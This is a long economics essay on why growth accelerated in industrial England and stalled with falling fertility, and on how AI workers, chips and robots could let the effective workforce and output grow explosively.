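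Wages took generations to approach these levels. In 1860 the level they were heading toward was still more than five times the actual wage. On these estimates, English workers would have become much richer even if families had never started having fewer children as incomes rose. The slow adjustment of wages also helps explain the efflorescences, since a few centuries of modest progress could raise wages well above their old level, and they would take centuries to fall back after progress stopped.

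### Growth that outran families

Christiano thinks incomes rose once technology improved faster than the population could grow. Slate Star Codex dates this to around 1650, when English incomes and population began to rise together.

To hold wages down, population has to grow at the rate of productivity growth divided by α. With the estimates above of 3 percent productivity growth a decade and an α of 0.49, that is about 0.6 percent a year. England's population grew faster than that between 1740 and 1860, at about 1 percent a year, so the limit on births does not explain why incomes rose in the seventeenth century. Plague and late marriage kept population growth below its potential, and the population hardly grew between 1660 and 1700.

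By 1860 Christiano's explanation works much better. With productivity growing at 6 percent a decade and α down to 0.22, population would have had to grow by about 2.7 percent a year to hold wages down, faster than world population has ever grown. Using a different method, Tepper and Borowiecki estimate that the fastest population growth Britain could sustain rose dramatically during the Industrial Revolution, well before incomes grew at modern rates.

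The English figures only partly support Christiano's view that industrialisation continued an older acceleration. Faster invention helped growth outpace births, but most of the rise from 0.6 to 2.7 percent came from the fall in α.

### Production that needed less land

Bouscasse and colleagues argue that the decisive change after 1760 was production's declining dependence on land. This is harder to reconcile with one continuous process, because Kremer's simple equation keeps land's share constant. Halving that share doubles the population growth that a given rate of invention can support, so output can accelerate even without more inventors or greater inventiveness per person.

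Kremer could answer that the steam engine and deep mining were inventions, and that a larger population was more likely to produce them. The escape from land would then result from the older process, but its timing would depend on which inventions came first and where the coal was. There would also be little reason to expect steady acceleration afterwards, because an economy can lose most of its dependence on land only once. Another such acceleration would require escaping a different constraint, today most likely labour.

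### Families that chose education

The economist Oded Galor attributes the escape from stagnant living standards to parents having fewer children and educating them better. In his unified growth theory, which Naudé uses for several of his steps towards industry, technology improves faster when the population is larger and better educated. Parents care about their own consumption and their children's total future earnings, which they can raise by having more children or by educating each one better. While technology changes slowly, education brings little return, so parents mostly use extra income to have more children. As the population grows, technology improves faster, until education raises earnings enough for parents to choose smaller families and more schooling. Education then speeds up technology further, and slower population growth lets incomes keep rising.

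This gives the strongest reason to expect a continuous process to produce a sudden change. Technology and population grow gradually for thousands of years, and living standards take off when progress crosses a threshold, without any outside event.

In England, however, the switch came too late to have started the rise. The population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, and higher incomes became associated with smaller families only in the late nineteenth century. Productivity had been growing since about 1600 and wages since about 1800. A weaker form of the choice may have existed earlier, since late marriage limited family size and left parents more to spend on each child. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that this preference for better-educated children may be one reason population responded so weakly to income. Galor's theory is therefore a better explanation of why the gains lasted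 than of why they began. It also implies that the switch protected incomes but weakened Kremer's loop, because extra output no longer increased the population.

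## Why growth stopped accelerating when population growth slowed

World population growth peaked at 2.3 percent a year in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). An estimate based on older data put the peak at 2.1 percent in 1968. World output stopped accelerating at about the time population growth peaked. The doubling of output that ended in the mid-1960s took about 15 years, and each one since has taken roughly 20, according to the blogger McDonald's *The scary, scary singularity*.

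Growth in income per person at the frontier (the most technically advanced economies) stopped accelerating earlier. In the United States, which economists usually take to represent the frontier, income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, as Tom Davidson notes in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy.

### Machines instead of children

The demographic transition is the fall in birth rates that accompanies rising income. Death rates usually fall first, so population grows fast for several decades before families shrink. Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 today, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*.

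Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, argues that growth stopped accelerating because richer parents started having fewer children. Extra output then went into machines and schooling instead of extra people. A tractor can replace several farmhands, but "tractors can't invent things", so the economy kept growing without adding inventors any faster.

The dates support this less well than they seem to. The slowdown in population growth that began in 1963 could not have stopped world output accelerating in the 1960s by reducing the supply of researchers, because people born in 1963 were not old enough to be researchers until the mid-1980s. Part of the coincidence is arithmetic, since population growth is a component of output growth. When the doubling time of output rose from 15 to 20 years, annual growth fell from about 4.7 to 3.5 percent. Population growth has fallen by 1.4 percentage points since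 its peak, which could account for much of that drop without any effect on invention.

Davidson's dates fit the argument better. He puts the transition at about 1880, when birth rates in the developed countries began to fall despite rising incomes. Most inventors lived in those countries, and frontier growth stopped rising about a generation later. World output could keep accelerating for another sixty years because death rates were falling elsewhere and poorer countries were starting to catch up.

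Population growth slowed, but the population still rose from about 3 billion in 1960 to 8.3 billion now. By Kremer's simple equation, technology should therefore be improving almost three times as fast as in 1960. It isn't, so something must have offset the effect of the extra people.

### A model in which ideas get harder to find

The usual answer is that each further improvement takes more research than the last. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses the general rule that Kremer borrowed from him, but counts researchers instead of the whole population:

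growth rate of technology = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is the number of researchers, λ is the earlier ψ, and β is 1 − φ. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their results. If β is above zero, a given number of researchers produces smaller percentage gains as technology advances.

For technology to grow steadily, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, that gives

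long-run growth rate of technology = λn / β

Economists call this model semi-endogenous because people inside the model produce the ideas, but long-run growth depends on population growth, which the modeller sets from outside.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, roughly what Jones infers from US data. Each doubling of technology then cuts the percentage gain from a given number of researchers to an eighth. If the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, technology improves by 1 percent a year. The table starts from these growth rates and shows income per person, with today's level set at 1, if the number of researchers keeps growing, stops growing, or starts to shrink. It assumes that income rises in proportion to technology.

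| Years from now | Researchers grow 3% a year | Number stays constant | Researchers shrink 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 7.39 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 1.59 |

With a constant number of researchers, growth falls from 1 percent to 0.25 percent after a century and keeps falling, though it never reaches zero. A shrinking research force never gets beyond the level that a constant one reaches in 100 years.

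The best evidence that β is above zero comes from individual technologies. Between 1971 and 2010, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. By the end of that period, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Even so, β is only about 0.2 for semiconductors, compared with around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

### How growth stayed at 2 percent

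The model seems to predict that frontier growth should have slowed long ago, since the US labour force grew by only about 1 percent a year. Jones explains the steady 2 percent annual growth in US income since the 1950s by adding up its sources.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of workers doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 |
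| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Every source of growth in income per person except population growth has a limit. Americans gained nearly a year of schooling per decade during the twentieth century, but years of schooling can't keep rising forever, and graduation rates have levelled off since the 1990s. The share of workers doing research can't rise above 100 percent. After these sources run out, income per person would grow by about 0.3 percent a year and take more than two centuries to double, compared with 35 years at the old rate.

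Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between research and population doesn't test the model. He assumes that λ/β is one third, multiplies it by labour-force growth of 1 percent to get the 0.3 points, and assigns the rest of the growth from new ideas to the rising share of researchers. Counts of researchers provide more independent evidence. In the United States, their number grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003, but only 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Growth in researchers slowed similarly in other rich countries. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, though it's unclear how much Chinese research advances the frontier and how much is catching up.

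### The stagnation scenario

The UN's main projection (2024) is that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, but the peak could come much sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). They estimate that the world needs about 2.2 births per woman to keep its population constant, because some children die young, and that the global fertility rate has probably just fallen below that level.

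In *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022), a population shrinking by 1 percent a year ends up only 60 to 90 percent richer than today, depending on the values of λ and β. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. It happens even if ideas don't get harder to find. With β at zero, a constant population's income would grow steadily forever, but a shrinking population's income would still level off at about 2.7 times today's. When Jones lets families choose how many children to have, delay could make the outcome permanent. Once technology growth falls to about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy no longer restores growth, because there is already so much knowledge per person that an extra child's ideas add almost nothing.

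None of this is a forecast, and many people who could do research don't. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two per thousand people. Jones estimates that as countries such as China and India develop, they could multiply the number of researchers by three to seven and add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Women made up less than 12 percent of US inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could add as much as 0.3 points.

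The demographer Wolfgang Lutz, quoted by IIASA, a research institute in Austria, argues that societies can thrive with fewer births if they invest in education and productivity. He may well be right about the next few decades, but for better education to replace population growth indefinitely, each generation would have to learn faster in proportion to what its parents knew. For example, a child whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill would need to learn twice as much per hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens.

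### Other explanations of the slowdown

Perhaps the easy inventions ran out. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) raises this possibility and warns that the same problem could slow growth from AI. Ideas also get harder to find in the population account, so the research figures are consistent with both explanations. The two differ on whether growth would have kept accelerating if richer families had gone on having more children.

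Kremer's general formula gives a rough answer. In the notation used here, growth accelerates if λ minus the land share times β is above zero. If λ is 1, β is 3 and the land share is 15 percent, Allen's figure for industrial Britain, the result is 0.55, so growth would have continued to accelerate strongly. With Kremer's land share of one third, the result is zero, and growth would have been only exponential. Davidson concludes from a range of growth models that the acceleration would have continued without the demographic transition, and that the transition would have ended it even if ideas had been much easier to find. The first conclusion seems to depend on modern production needing little land. The calculation is also a problem for Kremer's account of the farming era, when land mattered more. Either ideas were easier to find then, or growth accelerated less than he thought.

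Recent mathematics provides some evidence against the view that ideas are running out. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem, with a counterexample simple enough to check by hand. This suggests that at least some discoveries could be found with more effort or a different kind of search. It is weaker evidence about engines or crops, because researchers in those fields also have to run physical experiments.

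The end of catch-up growth is a better explanation than a shortage of inventors for why growth in world output stopped accelerating. Countries that are catching up slow down as they approach the most advanced economies. But this can't explain why growth in the most advanced economies stopped accelerating around 1900, since they had nobody to catch up with. Catch-up growth also didn't end in the 1960s. China's came later, at up to 10 percent a year, and world output still took about 20 years to double.

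Institutions clearly affect productivity. In Italy and Spain, productivity fell for two decades. Lost knowledge can't explain a fall that large, so both countries must have started using their workers and capital less well. But institutions could explain the frontier's steady 2 percent growth only if they had worsened at just the rate needed to cancel an acceleration. Jones estimates that the United States came to use talent better, mainly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, though studies of manufacturing suggest some deterioration.

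The economist Pietro Peretto offers a more precise rival explanation. In his model, a growing economy attracts new firms, which spread research more thinly and hold growth at a constant rate, whatever happens to population. Davidson objects that the number of firms would then have to grow faster than the number of people, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. The coming decades could provide a better test, because as the number of researchers levels off, frontier growth should stay near 2 percent if Peretto is right and fade if Jones is right. AI may make this test harder to interpret by adding to research effort.

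If industrialisation was a single switch from slow to fast growth, there is less to explain, because growth would stop accelerating once the switch was complete. The twentieth-century data fit this account about as well as they fit the population account. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75 percent to semi-endogenous models being the explanation for recent steady growth, which seems somewhat high given how many accounts predict the same steady growth.

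### Why the cause matters for decoupling

Decoupling labour from population means that building machines could increase the supply of labour, whatever the number of people. If a shortage of researchers is holding growth back, machines that do research would relieve it. But if useful discoveries have largely run out, more workers with more equipment could still raise total output without restoring the old loop between output and invention.

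The speed of human reproduction would have limited that loop even without the demographic transition. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that in semi-endogenous models, a limit on population growth also limits economic growth. A population that doubles every 25 years grows by about 2.8 percent a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3, that supports technology growth of only 0.9 percent a year.

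If firms could build researchers, and their effective number grew by 30 percent a year as a result, the same formula would give long-run technology growth of 10 percent a year. Stagnation follows if the number of researchers depends on births, but explosive growth becomes possible if that number depends on investment. This is why Davidson can conclude that both outcomes are plausible this century. He defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year.

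The population account therefore only has to be partly right. When ideas become harder to find, extra researchers improve technology by less, but they still improve it. Even with β at 6, close to the estimate for corn, research effort growing by 30 percent a year would improve technology by 5 percent a year.

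## How AI could let the workforce grow without more people

A person takes about twenty years to raise and train, and then does one person's work. Training an AI system is also expensive, but its developer pays for that once and can then copy the trained system onto any suitable computer. The number of AI workers therefore depends on how much hardware there is to run them. If AI systems could do most human work, firms could use extra output to buy hardware for more AI workers, who would produce the output to pay for still more. Extra food once let families raise more children, who grew more food in turn, but that cycle was much slower.

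For this argument to work, machines would only have to match people at most important mental tasks, Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum. He was thinking of computer simulations of scanned brains, and guessed that the first might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A firm could also train a few machines intensely and copy only the best, whereas every human doctor has to go through medical school. Today's AI systems are also expensive to train and cheap to copy, though they aren't simulated brains.

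Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, while the number of researchers in the United States has recently grown by about 2 percent a year. The calculation relies on a rough estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 computations a second, but the accuracy of that figure matters much less than whether the software can do a good researcher's job. If matching a researcher took ten times as much computation, the same chips would support only 1 million virtual researchers, but at the recent pace the stock would grow tenfold in less than three years.

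### More workers, cheaper workers and more researchers

More workers would speed up growth even if nobody invented anything new. Hanson thinks that being able to make and retire workers as needed could easily double or quadruple growth rates. In a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he goes further and argues that the economy could plausibly double every month or so if there were substitutes for almost all factory workers. Factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, he writes, but extra capital is of little use without workers, so economies have to grow mainly through innovation.

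Hanson thinks this is a likelier cause of the next acceleration than the intelligence explosion Good described. People can imagine thousands of feedback loops, but history contains perhaps five sudden jumps in growth, so he wants strong evidence before expecting any particular loop to cause the next one. He also thinks that if machines must be as smart as people before they can improve themselves, factory-made machine labour will come first. That order is doubtful, because AI may automate cognitive tasks before physical ones. Forethought's *the industrial explosion* argues that it will, partly because written records of cognitive work are plentiful and data on physical work are expensive to collect. AI systems could then design better AI systems while factories still needed people.

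AI workers would also get cheaper. According to Forethought, the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. Together these trends would cut the cost of a given piece of cognitive work by about 65 percent a year, so work that cost $100,000 today would cost about $550 in five years. Robots are improving more slowly, so physical work would not get cheaper as fast. Falling prices give firms a reason to delay buying. If computer prices halve every two years, a computer has to earn almost 30 percent of its price in its first year to cover its loss of value.

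The third effect is more researchers, who could improve technology, including the design of AI workers. AI already supplies ideas as well as labour. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

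*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how these effects reinforce one another. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI more capable. Growth also generates data for training. The paper argues that this loop already operates inside AI firms, where revenue pays for chips. A single firm can sustain the loop with money that customers used to spend elsewhere, but the whole economy can sustain it only if total output rises.

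### The simplest model

Extra machines can't sustain growth by themselves today because people have to use them. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, imagines handing out more and more good laptops around the world. Output would probably rise at first, but eventually there would be more laptops than people to use them.

Suppose an economy produces output worth one third of its capital each year, reinvests 25 percent of that output, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear. Investment equals 8.3 percent of the capital stock, so capital grows by 3.3 percent after wear. If labour and technology stay fixed, and capital has its usual weight of one third in production, each doubling of capital raises output by only 26 percent. Investment therefore falls relative to the capital stock. Growth stops when investment only just replaces what wears out, by which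 point capital has slightly more than doubled and output is 29 percent higher.

If machines can do all the work, firms can build every input. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, because they don't have to share a fixed number of workers:

output = A × K

Here K is the stock of machines of every kind, including AI workers, and A is output per unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe A as "how many machines a machine can build per year". Each year the economy adds the reinvested share of output to its capital and loses some to depreciation. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

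growth = (share reinvested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Economists call this an AK model. With the figures above, growth is again 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3.3 percent, but it never slows. Full automation would therefore not make this economy grow faster at first.

Fast growth also requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce. Suppose a machine produces output worth its cost in a year, so that A is 1. If the economy reinvests 50 percent of its output and loses 20 percent of its capital each year, it grows by 50% × 1 − 20%, or 30 percent a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The table uses the same reinvestment and depreciation rates and varies only how long a machine takes to produce output worth its cost.

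| Time to earn cost | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 3 years | −3% |
| 2 years | 5% |
| 1 year | 30% |
| 6 months | 80% |
| 3 months | 180% |

Today's wages are a poor guide to this number. While robots are rare, a $50,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year earns back its cost in a year. Once robots are plentiful, the value of that work falls, and the mines, factories and power stations that robots need become the scarce part. The relevant cost includes all of these as well as the robots.

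Trammell and Korinek use a model of this kind, in which firms divide capital between robots and other equipment. If labour has a weight of two thirds in production, output per unit of capital (A) rises with the two-thirds power of the number of robots a dollar buys. Robots that cost an eighth as much would raise A fourfold. In the slow economy above, that would lift growth from 3.3 to 28 percent a year, bringing it close to the second case.

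Trammell and Korinek point out that even if robots stay expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, as long as machines can do all the work at some price. If wages grew 2 percent a year, a machine that costs twice as much as the worker it replaces would break even after about 35 years.

At the reinvestment and depreciation rates in the table, Hanson's monthly doubling would require machines to earn back their cost in about three weeks, or about six weeks even if people reinvested everything. The speed of today's factories is weak evidence that a whole economy could do this, because a factory can ship goods quickly by buying parts, materials and electricity made with other firms' capital. An economy doubling every month would also have to double its mines and power stations every month.

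The reinvested share could also change. According to the abstract of Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), people's impatience limits growth in the familiar slow mode, and the world's wealth limits it in a fast mode. If returns were very high, people might reinvest far more than they do today, or they might save less because they expected to be rich anyway. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than owners of capital, so a shift of income towards owners could raise the share. They add that, under standard assumptions about savers, spending can't rise fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if A keeps improving.

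The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth*, a critical essay, traces Davidson's projection to the AK model's assumption that extra capital never brings diminishing returns. This is a fair description of what drives the result. The assumption is reasonable for anything that firms can build, but they can't build land or ore deposits. A less extreme version gives these fixed inputs a constant share of income. With a constant population, long-run growth is then

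growth of output = growth of technology / share of income going to fixed inputs

At present the fixed inputs include people. The table shows long-run growth if technology improves by 1 percent a year.

| Income going to people and natural resources | Growth of output |
|---|---|
| 67% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |

Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. If machines replaced all labour and that share stayed the same, growth could rise more than tenfold, even with slightly diminishing returns to capital. The share would change if production needed some resource in nearly fixed proportions, and supplies of chips, power and robots could limit growth much sooner.

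### Automating production, research or both

Hanson automates production and leaves invention outside the model. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper usually dated 2001, lets the number of machine workers grow as fast as the demand for labour. His growth formula can be written as

growth = (g + h × n + c × p) / (1 − k − c)

Here g is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights h, c and k measure how much human labour, computers and other capital contribute to output. Hanson sets h at 0.25, c at 0.02 and k at 0.5. He assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Output then grows by 4.3 percent a year. If machines take over human work, the weight on human labour moves to computers, and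 growth rises to 45 percent a year, which doubles output every 18 months.

By his formula, if computer prices stayed constant, growth would be 2.9 percent before the change and 4.3 percent after it. More workers alone would raise growth by about half, and nearly all of the jump to 45 percent comes from falling computer prices. The forecast therefore depends heavily on those prices continuing to fall while computers take over most of the economy.

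Hanson calls his parameters conservative, and in one respect they are, since he assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. When he raises the weights by 20 percent, the doubling time drops below six months. But he also assumes that firms can build machines instantly and that machines never wear out, both of which favour fast growth.

In a variation, technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate. Moving less than 4 percent of labour's weight to machines then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust the variation, because past automation took over far more work without any such effect. Hanson sets it aside and uses the fixed rate.

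In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones start from the AK model and let technology raise A steadily. The growth rate then rises forever, although output is finite at every date. In the slow economy above, if A improved by 2 percent a year, growth would start at about 5 percent and reach 30 percent after roughly 70 years. Full automation could therefore lead to explosive growth within a lifetime, even if the machines were expensive at first and invention never sped up.

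They get a more extreme result when machines take over research while people still produce the goods. Better technology raises output, the extra output funds more machine researchers, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. For this to happen, the difficulty of finding new ideas must rise only slowly. In the notation of Jones's research model, β must be below 1, but Jones, one of the three co-authors, has inferred a value of about 3 from US data.

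Trammell and Korinek use the higher estimate and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If capital does the research and grows in line with technology, then

growth rate of technology = constant × A^(λ−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and λ measures how strongly results respond to research effort. If λ is 1 and β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate to a quarter, compared with an eighth when the number of researchers is fixed. Growth still fades if population is constant. If population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

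Automated research could still bring a long surge of invention before growth faded. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of US national income, so firms could multiply it many times. A surge might be enough, because machine researchers could invent machines that do the remaining production work.

The estimate for the whole economy may also be too low for AI. Research alone can produce explosive growth only if the ratio λ/β exceeds 1. Trammell and Korinek report that this ratio is one third for the whole economy, but about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software. Human research also tends to draw in less able people as it expands, whereas firms could run many copies of the best AI researcher. In one estimate that removes this effect, the ratio for the whole economy rises to three fifths, still below 1.

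Some obstacles would remain however many researchers there were. Experiments may have to be done in sequence, and some knowledge comes only from using a technology. Faster invention also shortens the time an inventor can profit from a product before someone invents a better one, which could weaken the incentive to invent.

Davidson assumes that AI takes over both production and research. Total labour is then human labour plus AI labour, and output can be used to buy more AI labour. In his account, the loop between output and invention broke around 1880, when birth rates began to fall, and AI workers would restore it. Ideas would still get harder to find, but the number of researchers could grow at an accelerating rate. Trammell and Korinek agree that if production and research are both fully automated, growth becomes hyperbolic whatever the value of β, as long as nothing else is in short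 supply.

Partial automation might be enough. Let m be the weight of machines in production and r their weight in research. If λ is 1, growth accelerates when

r / (1 − m) > β

The left-hand side combines the two loops. A larger m means each improvement in technology leads to more machines, and a larger r means those machines contribute more to the next improvement.

| Machines' weight in research | Needed in production if β is 3 | Needed in production if β is 1 |
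|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | any |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% |

Capital's weight in production today is about one third. At Jones's estimate of β, automating research completely would therefore not be enough, but capital's weight in production would need to rise by about a third less than if only half of research were automated. These thresholds assume that each kind of work keeps a constant weight however cheap the other becomes. If some remaining human work is a bottleneck, partial automation achieves much less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that economists are still divided on this, and contrasts Jones's emphasis on weak links with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes them.

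Davidson gives a probability of more than one third that AI able to do all human work would lead to explosive growth. By contrast, all the experts in the forecasting survey he cites thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average below 5 percent a year to 2100. But the survey gave them growth data only for the twentieth century and didn't ask about AI. Their answers are therefore evidence of what economists expect by default, but little evidence of what would happen if AI could do all human work.

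### From land to labour

England's shift to coal and steam is a partial precedent for removing such a constraint. It made production less dependent on land, whose weight in the model by Bouscasse and colleagues fell from 0.54 to 0.29 in the century before 1860.

Labour may now limit production as land did before the switch to coal. Computing grew quickly from about 1970, but most production still needed people, much as early industry still needed land. AI could replace labour, which grows slowly, with an input that firms can expand, as coal did for land.

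The formula for fixed inputs implies that, when land's weight is 54 percent, a 1 percent improvement in technology could eventually support about 1.9 percent more output, once population and capital have adjusted. When land's weight is 29 percent, it could support 3.4 percent more. If AI reduced the combined weight of labour and natural resources from 67 to 5 percent, the same improvement would support 20 percent more output instead of 1.5. Ending the dependence on labour completely would therefore be a much bigger change than Britain's partial reduction in its dependence on land.

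Higher productivity alone would not let the workforce grow without more people. Farming made land far more productive than foraging did, but it left people as dependent on land as before, and population growth absorbed most of the gains. If AI made every worker twice as productive but production still needed the same mix of people and machines, its effect would be more like that of farming than that of steam power.

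The parallel with coal holds only if the services that AI systems perform, with or without robot bodies, grow to make up most of the economy and take very little human work to supply. AI revenue is growing fast enough to transform the economy if the trend lasts until 2030. But growth from a small base is weak evidence of what will happen after another tenfold increase. People also do a much wider variety of things than farmland did, and as incomes rise they spend more on services such as health care, which still need many workers.

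The labour share has not fallen much in the 2020s. Trammell and Korinek also find no sign in economic data that machines have become a general replacement for workers, since growth isn't rising and capital's share of income has risen only modestly, if at all. They caution that there might be little warning in the data if automation began with research. Even so, the current figures are consistent with an economy that still depends on people about as much as before.

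A more direct test would measure how much human labour goes into AI itself. Building and running an AI system takes application developers, chip designers, factory technicians, construction crews and power-plant staff, as well as the people who make their equipment. Nobody seems to have seriously estimated labour's share of the cost across this supply chain, or how that share is changing. If it stayed high, AI firms would have to keep hiring as they expanded, and the supply of people would still limit the AI workforce. A steep fall would be early evidence of decoupling, and it could appear before AI was a large enough part of the economy to affect the national labour share.

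## How fast chips, power and robots would let an AI workforce grow

World population grows by less than 1 percent a year. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to the *Data Insights* series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

The same hardware also does more useful work than before. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of how well hardware runs trained models (inference). Capacity for running agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

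| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 0.8% | 87 years |
| Human research effort | 4% | 18 years |
| Computing capacity of new AI chips | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 5 months |
| AI research effort, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 5 months |
| AI research effort, trend in early 2025 | 25-fold | 11 weeks |

The figures for research effort come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought. The paper measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. It calculates 25-fold yearly growth by multiplying the growth in hardware available to run AI (2.5-fold a year) by the gain in efficiency (tenfold a year).

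The paper concludes that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human effort. This is the ratio of their percentage growth rates, since AI effort grows 25-fold, a rise of 2,400 percent, while human effort grows 4 percent. Measured by doubling time, which is probably the fairer comparison, AI effort grows about 80 times faster.

The hardware figure has held up, and the tenfold gain in efficiency has roughly held up too. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks, though part of that comes from cheaper hardware. But benchmarks are narrower than jobs, and a small new model can match an old model's score without being as useful. The 25-fold figure is for growth in the number of AI workers of a fixed quality. If firms always want the newest and most demanding models,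 the number of AI workers grows more slowly while each one becomes more capable. The paper argues that firms would choose this only when it was profitable, so 25-fold underestimates growth in total effort.

The paper's argument doesn't require growth nearly this fast. Its model allows for ideas getting harder to find. In that model, fitting a century of technical progress into a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade, almost doubling every year. In the paper's conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold. The argument is easier to challenge on whether AI can do all the work of research and whether so many AI researchers could work at once. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that progress could depend on how well people or machines can divide research into parts and recombine the results.

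### From chips to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. The calculation starts from a daily total of about 19 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so by that measure OpenAI's models would equal 80 million people. But on software tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million people.

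Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing capacity by the estimated speed of the human brain, a method also used in some other estimates. This gave only about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer. Estimates of the current AI workforce are therefore very rough, but the growth rate matters more. If the workforce grows 4.6-fold a year, a 70-fold error changes when it reaches a given size by less than three years.

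*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the chips manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with the best models, or nearly 2 billion with cheap ones. An agent can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, so agents using the best models could supply the working hours of roughly 140 million to 720 million people. These estimates count only work that AI can already do. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so there may well be demand for these agents.

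### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Adding robots takes longer than copying AI software, because each robot has to be built. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth in physical production that AI could set off, and divides it into three stages. It describes the analysis as a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise them in real time, while other systems could plan whole factories. Forethought estimates that this could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. It gets this figure by multiplying a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from people moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their office work.

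A tenfold gain in output looks high. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, would raise output only about 2.5-fold if they shared the existing machines and labour's weight in production were two thirds. Tripling that gives a gain of between seven and eight times. The best firms also tend to hire the best workers, so multiplying the two gains double-counts some of the difference. A one-time fivefold gain would still exceed the gain from a lifetime of growth at 2 percent a year.

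The second stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole could reproduce even though no single robot would copy itself. Most robots might be human-shaped at first, because today's equipment is designed for people, but specialised machines would eventually be more efficient.

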